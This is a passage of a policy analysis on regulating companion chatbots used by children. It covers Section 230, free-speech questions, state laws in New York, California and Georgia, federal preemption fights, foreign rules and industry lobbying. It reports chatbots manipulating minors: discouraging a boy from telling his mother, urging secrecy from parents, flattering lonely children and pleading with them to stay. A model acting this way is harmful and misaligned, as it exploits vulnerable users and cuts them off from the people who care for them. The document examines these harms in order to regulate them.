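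Families have unusually detailed evidence because the operator often has a record of every message. A transcript can show that a boy said he might tell his mother and that the chatbot discouraged him, but not what he would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. If one user defames another on a forum, the victim can generally sue the author but not the forum. The law doesn't protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information at issue.

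This protection fits a chatbot's reply poorly because the operator's model composes the reply, even though the user supplies the question. The law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Character.AI didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, but OpenAI has raised it against the Raines.

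OpenAI could argue that a model only rearranges text that other people wrote. That argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, and weak when it composes a message to a particular child. Character.AI is a harder case because users write the descriptions of many characters. A user who creates a cruel character has provided part of the information, but the model still writes the character's messages.

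Section 230 also doesn't protect a company from every claim about its own design. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously, because their claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted. A claim that a chatbot lacks an age check or keeps sending a child notifications is similar.

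### Whether a chatbot's reply is protected speech

The First Amendment may be a more serious obstacle. Courts apply it to private lawsuits as well as to government restrictions, because awarding damages for speech uses the state's power to punish it. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by parents whose son had died by suicide after listening to his music. Character.AI argued that its chatbots deserved similar protection.

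Conway wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She did allow Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling, which doesn't bind other judges, left the question open for later in the case, but the case settled before she answered it.

She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media platforms select posts. The majority regarded a platform's curation as expressive. Barrett agreed, but asked whether that would still be true if a company's owners relied on an AI model to identify hateful posts, because the people with constitutional rights might not have made an expressive choice. Barrett's question concerned the removal of posts, and a concurrence isn't binding.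 But the question also fits chatbots well, since nobody at the company chooses the particular sentence that a child reads.

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues for protecting AI output as speech. They accept that a program has no rights, but argue that its creators may have some and, more importantly, that its users have the right to read and to use AI to produce their own writing. For example, a state that banned chatbots from criticising its governor would be restricting what people can learn, regardless of who or what wrote the criticism.

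In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Cass Sunstein of Harvard also bases the protection on human speakers and listeners, and adds that AI output should get no more protection than the same words from a person. False advertising, for example, is still illegal when software writes it. The attorneys general made a related point in their letter by citing a 2019 Massachusetts decision that upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself.

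The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's reply doesn't communicate anything a person meant to convey, so a law that makes such output safer doesn't silence anyone. His approach would make regulation much easier, but it has difficulty accounting for the user's interest in receiving information. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot about contraception wants to learn something, and the state may be stopping her because it dislikes the answer.

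The listener-based view seems the strongest of these, and it allows a good deal of regulation. Courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that single out speech for its content. In 2011 the Supreme Court used that test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation between games and aggression but didn't prove causation. Much of the evidence on children and companion chatbots is also correlational.

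New York's ban on flattery and emotional appeals is open to legal challenge because an official has to read a reply to decide whether it breaks the law. The state could answer that it is regulating a sales technique or a design. A required notice that a chatbot is a machine is easier to defend, since courts give states more freedom to require short factual disclosures from businesses. Limits on session length and notifications are also easier to defend, because they apply whatever the chatbot talks about.

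New York also makes adults pass an age check before they can use the restricted features. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, but it relied on the state's power to keep sexual material from children, and there is no comparable tradition of keeping flattery from them. Most of the new duties in New York and California start in 2027, so courts have had little chance to rule on them.

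### Penalties and rights to sue

New York relies on its attorney general to enforce its chatbot law, while California also lets injured people sue. The SB 1119 figures below come from the June draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, and the enacted amounts may differ.

| | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 (June draft) | New York's chatbot law |
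|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors; minors who suffer actual harm, or their parents | Attorney general |
| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Penalties of up to $5,000 per negligent and $15,000 per intentional violation, per child; actual and punitive damages | Money damages |
| Other remedies | Court orders, lawyers' fees | Court orders, lawyers' fees | Shutting down the chatbot, destroying data |

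The size of a penalty depends heavily on whether violations are counted by the child or by the day. New York's older law on AI companions, which requires notices and a crisis protocol, allows up to $15,000 a day. If an operator negligently failed for 30 days to tell 10,000 children that they were talking to AI, the New York penalty could reach 30 × $15,000, or $450,000. Under the June draft of SB 1119, with one negligent violation per child, the penalty could reach 10,000 × $5,000, or $50 million. If the failure were intentional, the SB 1119 figure would triple to $150 million.

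In the same example, SB 243 would yield $10 million only if all 10,000 children sued and showed an injury, which many couldn't do. Its $1,000 minimum helps a child whose injury is real but hard to value in dollars. The June draft of SB 1119 had no such minimum for private suits, so a family with a small loss might not find a lawyer.

New York's non-financial remedies could hurt a company more than a fine. In 2022 the FTC made the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, delete data it had collected illegally and any algorithms built with that data. A chatbot operator under a similar order might need to retrain its model.

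### Whether lawsuits make usable rules

A jury can find that a product was dangerous without explaining how to make it safe. If a jury finds that a chatbot made a boy dependent on it, the developer still doesn't know whether to shorten sessions, turn off memory or stop the chatbot from telling users it loves them. Another jury may also reach a different verdict. Other companies learn even less from settlements when the terms are secret.

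Lawsuits have nevertheless changed products. Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chats while families were suing it, and OpenAI announced parental controls shortly after the Raines sued. Both companies were also under pressure from press reports and impending laws, so the suits were not the only cause. Court cases can also bring out internal documents and give legislators specific failures to address.

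State settlements come closest to making rules, since a court can order a company to follow specific safeguards for years. But they bind only the companies that sign them. Levy reports that after Meta accepted new child-safety measures in its settlement, it quickly urged competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI is now also asking for policies that apply to the whole industry. It has an obvious interest in them, but it is right that if only ChatGPT had a safeguard, teenagers could switch to a worse chatbot.

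Lawsuits are also slow. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and did not get the judge's final award until August 2026. Lawsuits work best for severe, well-documented injuries, so few lawyers would take the case of a girl who had slowly drifted away from her friends.

Statutes can make later lawsuits more useful. Once a law lists conduct operators must try to prevent, a family can cite the list instead of asking a jury to invent a standard, and companies know in advance what they must do. The family still has to prove causation, and courts still have to decide what "reasonable" means, but each decision clarifies a rule that applies to every operator.

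Compensation depends on the company having money. Brinsa reports that Character.AI is in bankruptcy and that one bidder would pay $10 million for assets including the app and its stored conversations. In a bankruptcy, secured lenders are usually paid before families with unpaid claims. Children's conversations with the chatbots could also pass to a new owner, and the bidder's offer depends on getting them without asking the users again.

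## States, national governments and international bodies

Most American rules and lawsuits on children's chatbots come from the states, so a teenager's legal protection depends partly on where she lives. The White House and some members of Congress want a national law that would override the states' AI rules. At the United Nations, campaigners have asked every government to legislate.

### The case for the states

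The states' first advantage over Congress is speed. New York legislators introduced the state's chatbot bill on 27 January 2026, and it takes effect just over 11 months later. The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it still isn't law.

States can also try different designs. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, up from the nearly 100 that Ambrose counted in August. Most bills never pass, but by September twelve states had laws on companion chatbots. Tobey and colleagues list the laws in California, Hawaii and New York as already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

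These laws differ in what they cover. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only chatbots that sustain a relationship over several conversations. Washington requires operators to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age, while several other states require this only for minors.

In principle, researchers could compare the results of different states' rules. New York's and Colorado's rules start in January 2027 and most of California's and Georgia's in July, so for six months teenagers in the first two states will have protections that those in the other two lack. But companies hold most of the data, and a company that gives every American teenager the same chatbot would remove the difference between the states.

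McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some key products.

### The case for a national rule

A national law would cover children in the 38 states that had no companion chatbot law in September. It would also protect children who travel. New York's chatbot law doesn't apply while a user is outside the state, so a girl from Buffalo could lose its protection on a family holiday in Florida.

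The other argument is that complying with many state laws is expensive, especially for small companies. If each law cost an operator $50,000 in legal advice and engineering, twelve would cost $600,000. Google could easily pay that, but a company with ten employees might not be able to. This is the most persuasive part of Ambrose's warning about a patchwork of state laws. She wants Congress to create her proposed "child flag" so that one signal would work in every state.

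However, a mistake in a national rule affects the whole country. If Congress had copied New York's limits on memory, for example, every state would have a rule with no explicit exception for safety.

### One operator, three states

Suppose an operator offers a companion chatbot that remembers earlier chats, asks users how they feel and discusses their personal lives. Rules in New York, California and Georgia all cover this chatbot. In July 2027, when all three states' rules will be in force, a 15-year-old in each state opens an account and gives her real age.

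| | New York | California | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Can accept her word that she is a minor | Uses the device signal, or protects every user as a child | Must act on what it knows or should know |
| AI notices | At the start and every three hours, under an older law | Periodically in long conversations | At the start and every hour |
| Memory | No personal or health information from earlier sessions | Off unless a parent turns it on | No default |
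| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | Tools to manage screen time |
| Parental controls | None required | Parent can change defaults and block access until she is 16 | Tools for her or a parent |
| "I'll miss you" at goodbye | Probably a violation | Reasonable measures against claiming emotions | Reasonable measures against simulating loneliness when she leaves |

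The older New York law took effect in November 2025, and the governor reminded companies about it in an open letter that month (WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025)).

Many of these duties are easy to combine. An operator that gives a notice at the start and every hour satisfies the Georgia and New York laws, and probably California's if the wording suits children. It could also apply California's time limits everywhere, since neither of the other laws forbids them.

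The two states' rules on memory are harder to satisfy together. California requires the operator to let a parent turn memory on. Under the final text published by the New York State Senate, the operator may not use a minor's personal or health information from an earlier session, and parents can't waive that rule. One version of the chatbot might satisfy both states if it remembered only impersonal details, such as which algebra topics the girl had covered.

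The Georgia General Assembly requires operators to have procedures for escalating "repeated or severe crisis indicators". If a girl sends two worrying messages a week apart, the chatbot can recognise the second as a repeat only by using information from the first, which New York's law appears to forbid. The operator could run a different version in each state, but it would need to know where each user was.

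The penalties also differ. New York's maximum is $25,000 per violation. Georgia's is $10,000 per knowing violation, but the total can be higher because Georgia counts each affected user and each day separately. Both laws target chatbots that encourage secrecy. If an operator knowingly let its chatbot urge 1,000 minors to hide their chats from their parents every day for 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $300 million in Georgia (1,000 × 30 × $10,000) and $25 million in New York if a court counted one violation per child.

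Of the three, only California's chatbot law has detailed advertising rules. The operator can't use personal information the girl reveals in a chat to target advertisements, and it must label any advertisements it shows her. It can still use her age, her approximate location and her interest in a product during that session to target them.

The example supports part of the patchwork argument, because a large company could handle these differences but a small one would struggle to keep up with twelve such laws. The differences don't show that a national rule should be weaker, since Congress could adopt the stricter version of most duties.

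### Federal bills on children and chatbots

The KIDS Act, a package the House passed in June, would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. All twelve state laws already require this, so the provision would mainly help children in other states. According to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), supporters describe the package as a federal floor, meaning states could set stricter rules. The package also leaves out language overriding state AI laws.

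Even so, 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. A federal minimum can cause disputes because courts may have to decide whether a state rule adds to it or conflicts with it. Congress could reduce the risk by stating plainly that states may require more.

Senators have proposed more demanding bills:

- The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, concentrates on parental controls.
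- The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would create a federal framework for safety, privacy and parents' involvement (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)).
- A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

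None of these bills had become law by early December. Each has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, so party disagreement alone doesn't explain the delay. The House and Senate disagree about a duty of care and about whether to override state AI laws. Any of the bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

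In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump sought to limit state AI laws through an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave state child safety laws in place. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the child safety exception would matter only if Congress adopted it.

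The White House described a narrower exception in the legislative framework it published in March 2026. States would keep "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even when AI generated the material. New York's chatbot law applies only to AI, so it might not count as generally applicable. An exception for "child safety" could therefore save all twelve companion chatbot laws or very few of them, depending on its wording.

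Three further proposals appeared in 2026:

- In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
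- Days later, the White House offered Congress a trade. It would support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification in return for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

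The White House's trade would affect children differently depending on where they live. A child in a state with no chatbot law could gain a duty of care and lose little, while a child in New York could gain the same duty but lose the ban on flattery and emotional appeals. A federal floor would avoid that loss but leave companies with most of the costs they complain about.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states have kept legislating despite Trump's warning. Georgia's Republican Senate majority leader, Jason Anavitarte, argued that the state's chatbot law fits the president's order because states have a role in protecting children online (Georgia Senate Press Office).

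Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. President Trump could veto such a standard.

### Britain, China and the European Union

UNICEF's June 2026 policy brief compares how six jurisdictions regulated chatbots and AI companions as of May. UNICEF urges governments to move from reacting to harm towards preventing it. Britain, China and the EU have moved towards prevention to different degrees.

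Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 deals mainly with social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it, said in 2024 that the act also covers some chatbots, including those that search several websites and those on services where users share chatbots they have made. A private chatbot that fits neither description may fall outside most of the act, even if children use it heavily.

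This gap mattered in early 2026, after people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom investigated the social network X, where people shared the images, but said it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. In February the government promised to extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would help with abuse images and with chatbots that encourage suicide, but it wouldn't cover chatbots that flatter lonely children, because doing so is legal.

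China has written rules specifically for AI that imitates people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The draft proposed a special mode for minors, a guardian's consent before a child could use AI for emotional companionship, and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, go further and ban services that give minors a virtual partner or relative.

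The Chinese approach is preventive, since large services also have to assess their safety and report to the authorities. It addresses attachment more directly than Britain's law does. But the same rules that protect children from manipulative chatbots also restrict political content, which gives the state more control over what chatbots may discuss. A democratic country could ban virtual partners without adopting those controls, although in the United States even that ban could face a free-speech challenge.

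The EU's AI Act bans AI that exploits children's vulnerability in seriously harmful ways. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a resolution asking for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms. Children aged 13 to 15 could use them with a parent's consent. The resolution isn't binding, because only the European Commission can formally propose EU legislation. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design, which could give it a way to regulate AI companions.

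Chinese rules forbid companies from offering a 15-year-old an AI boyfriend. The European Parliament's plan would allow it if a parent agreed. Britain's promised extension would mostly regulate whether the chatbot said anything illegal.

### The UN Dialogue and what campaigners asked of it

Companies sell chatbots across borders, so a child in a country with weak rules may get less protection from the same product. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 so that governments and others could discuss such problems, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but it can't make binding rules. The meeting could therefore draw attention to children without giving them a new enforceable right.

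More than 100 organisations tried to use the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance to press governments to pass laws, according to Biometric Update's *Pressure grows for AI regulation focused on children's safety*. The signatories of their joint statement, 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, include Amnesty International and children's groups in Bangladesh, Chile and Nigeria.

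The signatories' main demand is that governments keep AI systems away from children unless the systems respect children's rights and have been "independently shown to be safe". They would also ban human-like chatbots that foster unhealthy dependency until companies can show that they respect children's rights and safety. Other requests include limits on training AI with children's voices and images, remedies for children who are harmed, and action to stop companies from exploiting countries with weaker rules.

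The signatories write that "The challenge is no longer knowing what to do." That is true of some problems, since governments don't need more research before they ban sexual conversations with children or require crisis referrals. It is less true of emotional attachment, because companies still have no test that could prove a chatbot safe in that respect.

The demand is also very broad, because it covers systems that "affect" children as well as systems they use. Read literally, it would require independent proof of safety for software that helps a hospital schedule surgery. Governments could more sensibly begin with companion chatbots and AI toys, where children deal with the AI directly and companies can at least test for dangerous replies.

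The joint statement is not legally binding. Even a treaty normally binds only the countries that join it, which then have to impose duties on companies through their own laws. The Convention on the Rights of the Child works this way, but the United States, where OpenAI, Google and Meta are based, hasn't ratified it, so campaigners can't rely on it to make Congress act.

Other countries can still regulate what those companies offer within their borders. Britain's Children's Code, which Parliament required, applies the convention's best-interests principle to services used in Britain, including American ones.

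## How companies, parents, experts and children take part in writing rules

AI companies can pay lobbyists, lawyers and engineers to help draft government rules about children's AI, while most parents and teachers would have to do this work outside their jobs. California's SB 1119 is a good test of how much this imbalance matters, because legislators built it on a proposal that OpenAI had backed.

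### From a ballot measure to SB 1119

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Lobbyists for OpenAI and industry groups had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, said in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it would still have allowed educational chatbots, but that she was open to talks with the governor.

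Common Sense Media also tried to bypass the legislature with a ballot measure in California, where a group that collects enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. OpenAI planned a rival measure, and under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some AI systems for children, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026).

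On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age checks, parental controls, annual risk assessments and independent audits, and barred AI systems from manipulating children by making them emotionally dependent (Common Sense Media, 2026). A report on MEXC says that OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million towards getting the act on the ballot, and that the merged text dropped a clause allowing families to sue AI companies. The merger turned a rich opponent of Common Sense Media into an ally and spared OpenAI a new kind of lawsuit.

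Other advocates, who had worked with Common Sense Media on earlier bills, had no part in the deal. Two of these groups warned lawmakers that the measure was too narrow because it covered only "severe harms" and left out much emotional distress. John Bennett, who works for one of them, pointed out that if voters approved the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it (LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*).

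In March a wider coalition published an open letter, "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", signed by the privacy group EPIC. Its central argument was that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules" (EPIC, 2026). The record included lawsuits from at least seven families. That is a good reason to read OpenAI's proposals closely, but it doesn't show that a particular clause is bad. Bennett's point about the two-thirds vote seems stronger, because even a well-meant rule for chatbots may need correcting within a year.

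The sponsors put the measure on hold. Bauer-Kahan, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla based two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, on its framework. Supporters and opponents seemed to agree that the legislature was a better place to settle the matter, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

More groups could now ask for changes. A parents' group and a children's law institute wanted to add wording from New York's chatbot bill. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to ban features that simulate intimacy. TechNet complained that SB 1119 and the older SB 243 would set different schedules for reminding a child that a chatbot is AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted legislators to list specific conduct instead of defining sycophancy.

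Both sides got part of what they wanted. The final law removed the older schedule and the definition of sycophancy, and it added limits on simulated romance and on encouraging children to rely on a chatbot for emotional support.

| | Ballot measure, January | SB 1119, June draft | SB 1119, final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by families | Clause dropped | Allowed for any violation that causes actual harm | Allowed for certain kinds of violation |
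| Audits | Independent, reported to the attorney general | Every year, with the full report sent to the attorney general | Every two years, with a summary sent to the attorney general |
| Changing the law later | Two-thirds of the legislature | Ordinary majority | Ordinary majority |

OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, the day of the final amendments. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot* cites a Politico report that those amendments narrowed families' right to sue and that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change.

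Under the final law, families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notices to parents, default protections and harmful replies, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. They apparently can't sue just because an operator skipped its audit.

OpenAI gained a law that it could follow fairly easily and that also binds its competitors. The June draft would have required companies to delete children's chats within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. In its letter, OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". Ten days earlier, the company had launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with many of the protections the law requires.

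Families gained a right to sue that the ballot measure lacked. Common Sense Media secured a requirement for independent audits, which legislators had removed from SB 243 a year earlier after industry objections. Academic researchers lost the most, because the final law dropped a plan to give them anonymised audit data. On the whole, the legislative process improved the ballot measure, though companies also used the process to weaken outside scrutiny.

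### Google's part in other states

OpenAI negotiated its ballot measure publicly, at least after announcing the deal. In other states, it is harder to tell who wrote what. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the technology industry contributed heavily to many of this year's state chatbot bills. Some of the bills that became law exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots.

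Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March. All closely resembled a new Oregon law, with changes that favoured companies:

- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed inside another service.
- The bills limited lawsuits, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which an operator must treat a user as a child. Arizona's extra rules, for example, covered only minors who held an account.

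The first exemption matters most because it can leave out companion chatbots inside social media apps. Australia's regulator made companies close a similar gap in their draft codes.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes at a Hawaii hearing. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

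Bagchi also objected to Hawaii's wording, arguing that companies can't verify that a user is a minor without invading people's privacy. That is a serious objection to strict age checks, but it doesn't justify exempting a chatbot just because it is part of another product.

The matching text suggests that somebody coordinated the bills, but it doesn't show that Google wrote them. By September, all of these states except Arizona had a chatbot law. Two lawyers, Fox and Shah (2026), write in *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* that the exemptions may define Colorado's law.

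### What companies know that others don't

Amba Kak, who co-directs a research group that campaigns for AI regulation, says in the AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that companies can no longer oppose every rule, so they try to shape the rules instead. But excluding companies from the process would deprive rule-makers of information that nobody else has. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, a figure that no survey of parents could have produced.

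OpenAI's argument about memory shows why such knowledge is both useful and hard to trust. The company says memory helps ChatGPT recognise a worrying pattern across several conversations, which is a good argument against New York's memory rule. But OpenAI also has a commercial interest in memory, because it gives teenagers a reason not to switch to a competitor.

Legislators could ask for evidence instead of accepting or rejecting the argument outright. The company could run the same 1,000 simulated crises with memory on and off, and publish how many the chatbot missed each time. An outside tester could repeat the test. If memory greatly reduced the number of missed crises, legislators could write a narrow exception for safety without allowing the chatbot to ask a child about last week's quarrel.

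### Ways to share the drafting

Colorado handled one AI bill this year through a public process and another through a partly private one. Cynthia Montoya testified against the chatbot bill at a Senate committee hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Her daughter Juliana died by suicide at 13 after using Character.AI. The Miami Herald reports that Senator Kyle Mullica cited Juliana's death when he proposed requiring chatbots to shut down any conversation that turned sexual, and that the Senate agreed. Montoya still opposed the bill, which passed the Senate 24 to 11.

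The other bill set general rules for AI. Governor Jared Polis had convened a group to draft it on the recommendation of the state Chamber of Commerce, and the group's meetings were not fully public. With one exception, the bill was nearly identical to the group's draft, according to News From The States. A small group can settle technical details faster than a public hearing, but outsiders can't tell which compromises it considered or who asked for them. Montoya was able to put her case on record at an open hearing, though she didn't get the bill she wanted.

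Publishing a draft rule helps outsiders find mistakes before it takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) accepted public comments on its draft chatbot rules from 11 August to 26 October. It promised a revised draft by 23 September, but only comments received by 4 September could influence that version. Companies with compliance lawyers can easily respond in 24 days, but a parents' group that meets once a month may only just have heard about the draft by then. A longer first deadline and a two-page summary with sample conversations would help such groups.

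Advisory bodies can give parents and teachers a more regular role, but only if decision-makers have to consider their advice. OpenAI set up a council of eight experts on well-being in 2025 but kept the final decisions for itself. Even elected officials can be left out, as the Los Angeles school board was over its district's AI restrictions.

Members also need to be paid, since a teacher can't spend 20 working days a year reading audit reports for free. Since the 1980s, California's utility regulator has ordered utilities to cover the reasonable costs of consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to a decision, such as one on electricity prices. This has allowed the groups to employ lawyers and economists who challenge the companies' figures. But the groups are paid only afterwards, so the system favours organisations that can afford to wait. Parents on a chatbot panel would need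 payment in advance, preferably from a fund that all large operators pay into.

Researchers need access to data as well as a role in writing the rules. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to the public, including children. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. But the law's strongest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than most companion apps have.

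Attorneys general have also worked directly with companies. In 2008, attorneys general from 49 states agreed with the social network MySpace to create a task force on children's safety, which included Facebook, Google and Microsoft. It reported within a year that no single technology would solve the problem and that children faced bullying by other children more often than approaches from adult strangers. Some of the attorneys general, who had hoped for strong age verification, thought the report played down the danger from adults. The resulting argument about the evidence was useful. North Carolina and Utah started a similar task force on AI with OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2025. Such a group would be more credible if it published its disagreements and included members the companies hadn't chosen.

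Children have occasionally influenced rules too. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child consulted about 700 children and young people in more than 25 countries before it issued its 2021 general comment on digital technology. They told the committee that technology was vital to their lives, and the final text supports children's access to it as well as their protection. Without their input, adults worried about harm might have written a more restrictive document.

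Researchers will learn more by asking children what a chatbot said, what they did next and whether they wish they had done something else than by asking them to vote on a safeguard. A 12-year-old may love a chatbot that begs her to stay, just as she may love a game that keeps her up until midnight. Older teenagers can take a larger part. In Hawaii, the Young People's Alliance tracked the chatbot bill and campaigned for an alternative because its director, Sam Hiner, thought the bill would preserve weak protections.

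### How far the car-safety comparison goes

In CIPPIC's comparison with car safety, the government would require safeguards in chatbots, operators would build them in, and adults would teach children to use chatbots sensibly.

The history of seat belts supports giving government a large role. American law has required them in new cars since 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one person in seven wore them. Use rose to about nine in ten after most states made wearing them compulsory and police enforced the laws, helped by decades of publicity. Installing seat belts and advising people to wear them wasn't enough. Parental controls on chatbots may also go largely unused, judging by how few parents linked their accounts to their children's on Snapchat.

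Parents also have a harder job with a chatbot than with a car, because they can see whether a seat belt is fastened but not whether a chatbot has started discouraging their daughter from calling her friends. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that when Newsom signed the state's new child-safety laws, he said that parents "can't compete with the engineering" of social media companies. His point also applies to chatbots.

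Airbags are a better model for most safeguards because nobody has to remember to use them. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law endorsed by more than 70 organisations, compares harmful chatbots to cars whose airbags fail. A chatbot that never pleads with a child to stay protects her even if her parents have never opened the settings. Adults can then concentrate on what the operator can't do, such as noticing that she has stopped seeing her friends.

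Unlike a car maker, which doesn't earn more when a passenger gets hurt, a chatbot operator may earn more when a child becomes attached. Emotional dependence is also harder to measure than an airbag's performance, which engineers can test with a crash-test dummy in an afternoon, because it may take months to develop and look different in every child. A regulator therefore has to check the company's work more often than it checks a car's design, and researchers have to keep studying children after the chatbot passes its tests.

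### Sharing out one rule on emotional dependence

Suppose a state wants to stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent. Washington's proposal, as Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) describes it, would have banned "manipulative engagement techniques" that "prolong an emotional relationship with the user". That explains the aim well, but an engineer can't test a chatbot against it. A state could divide the remaining work like this:

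| Who | What they do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Bans encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot in place of people, and pays for the work below | Leave the main definition to industry |
| Regulator | Writes the test and the limit, and publishes examples of acceptable replies | Change the limit without publishing a draft |
| Operators | Supply usage data, say what is technically possible and test each new model | Vote on the limit or choose the outside tester |
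| Psychologists, parents and teachers | Judge sample replies for each age group, as paid members of a panel | Take money from an operator |
| Children | Describe conversations that made it hard to stop, and try out the notices | Give up the protection on behalf of other children |
| Outside testers and researchers | Repeat the test and study longer-term effects | Publish conversations that identify a child |

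The regulator might begin by having interviewers ask sixty children in three age groups, with their parents' permission, what chatbots say when the children want to leave. If one girl reported that her chatbot says it gets lonely at night, the panel might decide that this reply breaks the rule, while "Good luck in your maths test tomorrow" is fine. If an operator objected that its software often confuses the two kinds of reply, it would have to publish the software's error rate, and the regulator would then rewrite the examples if the problem was real.

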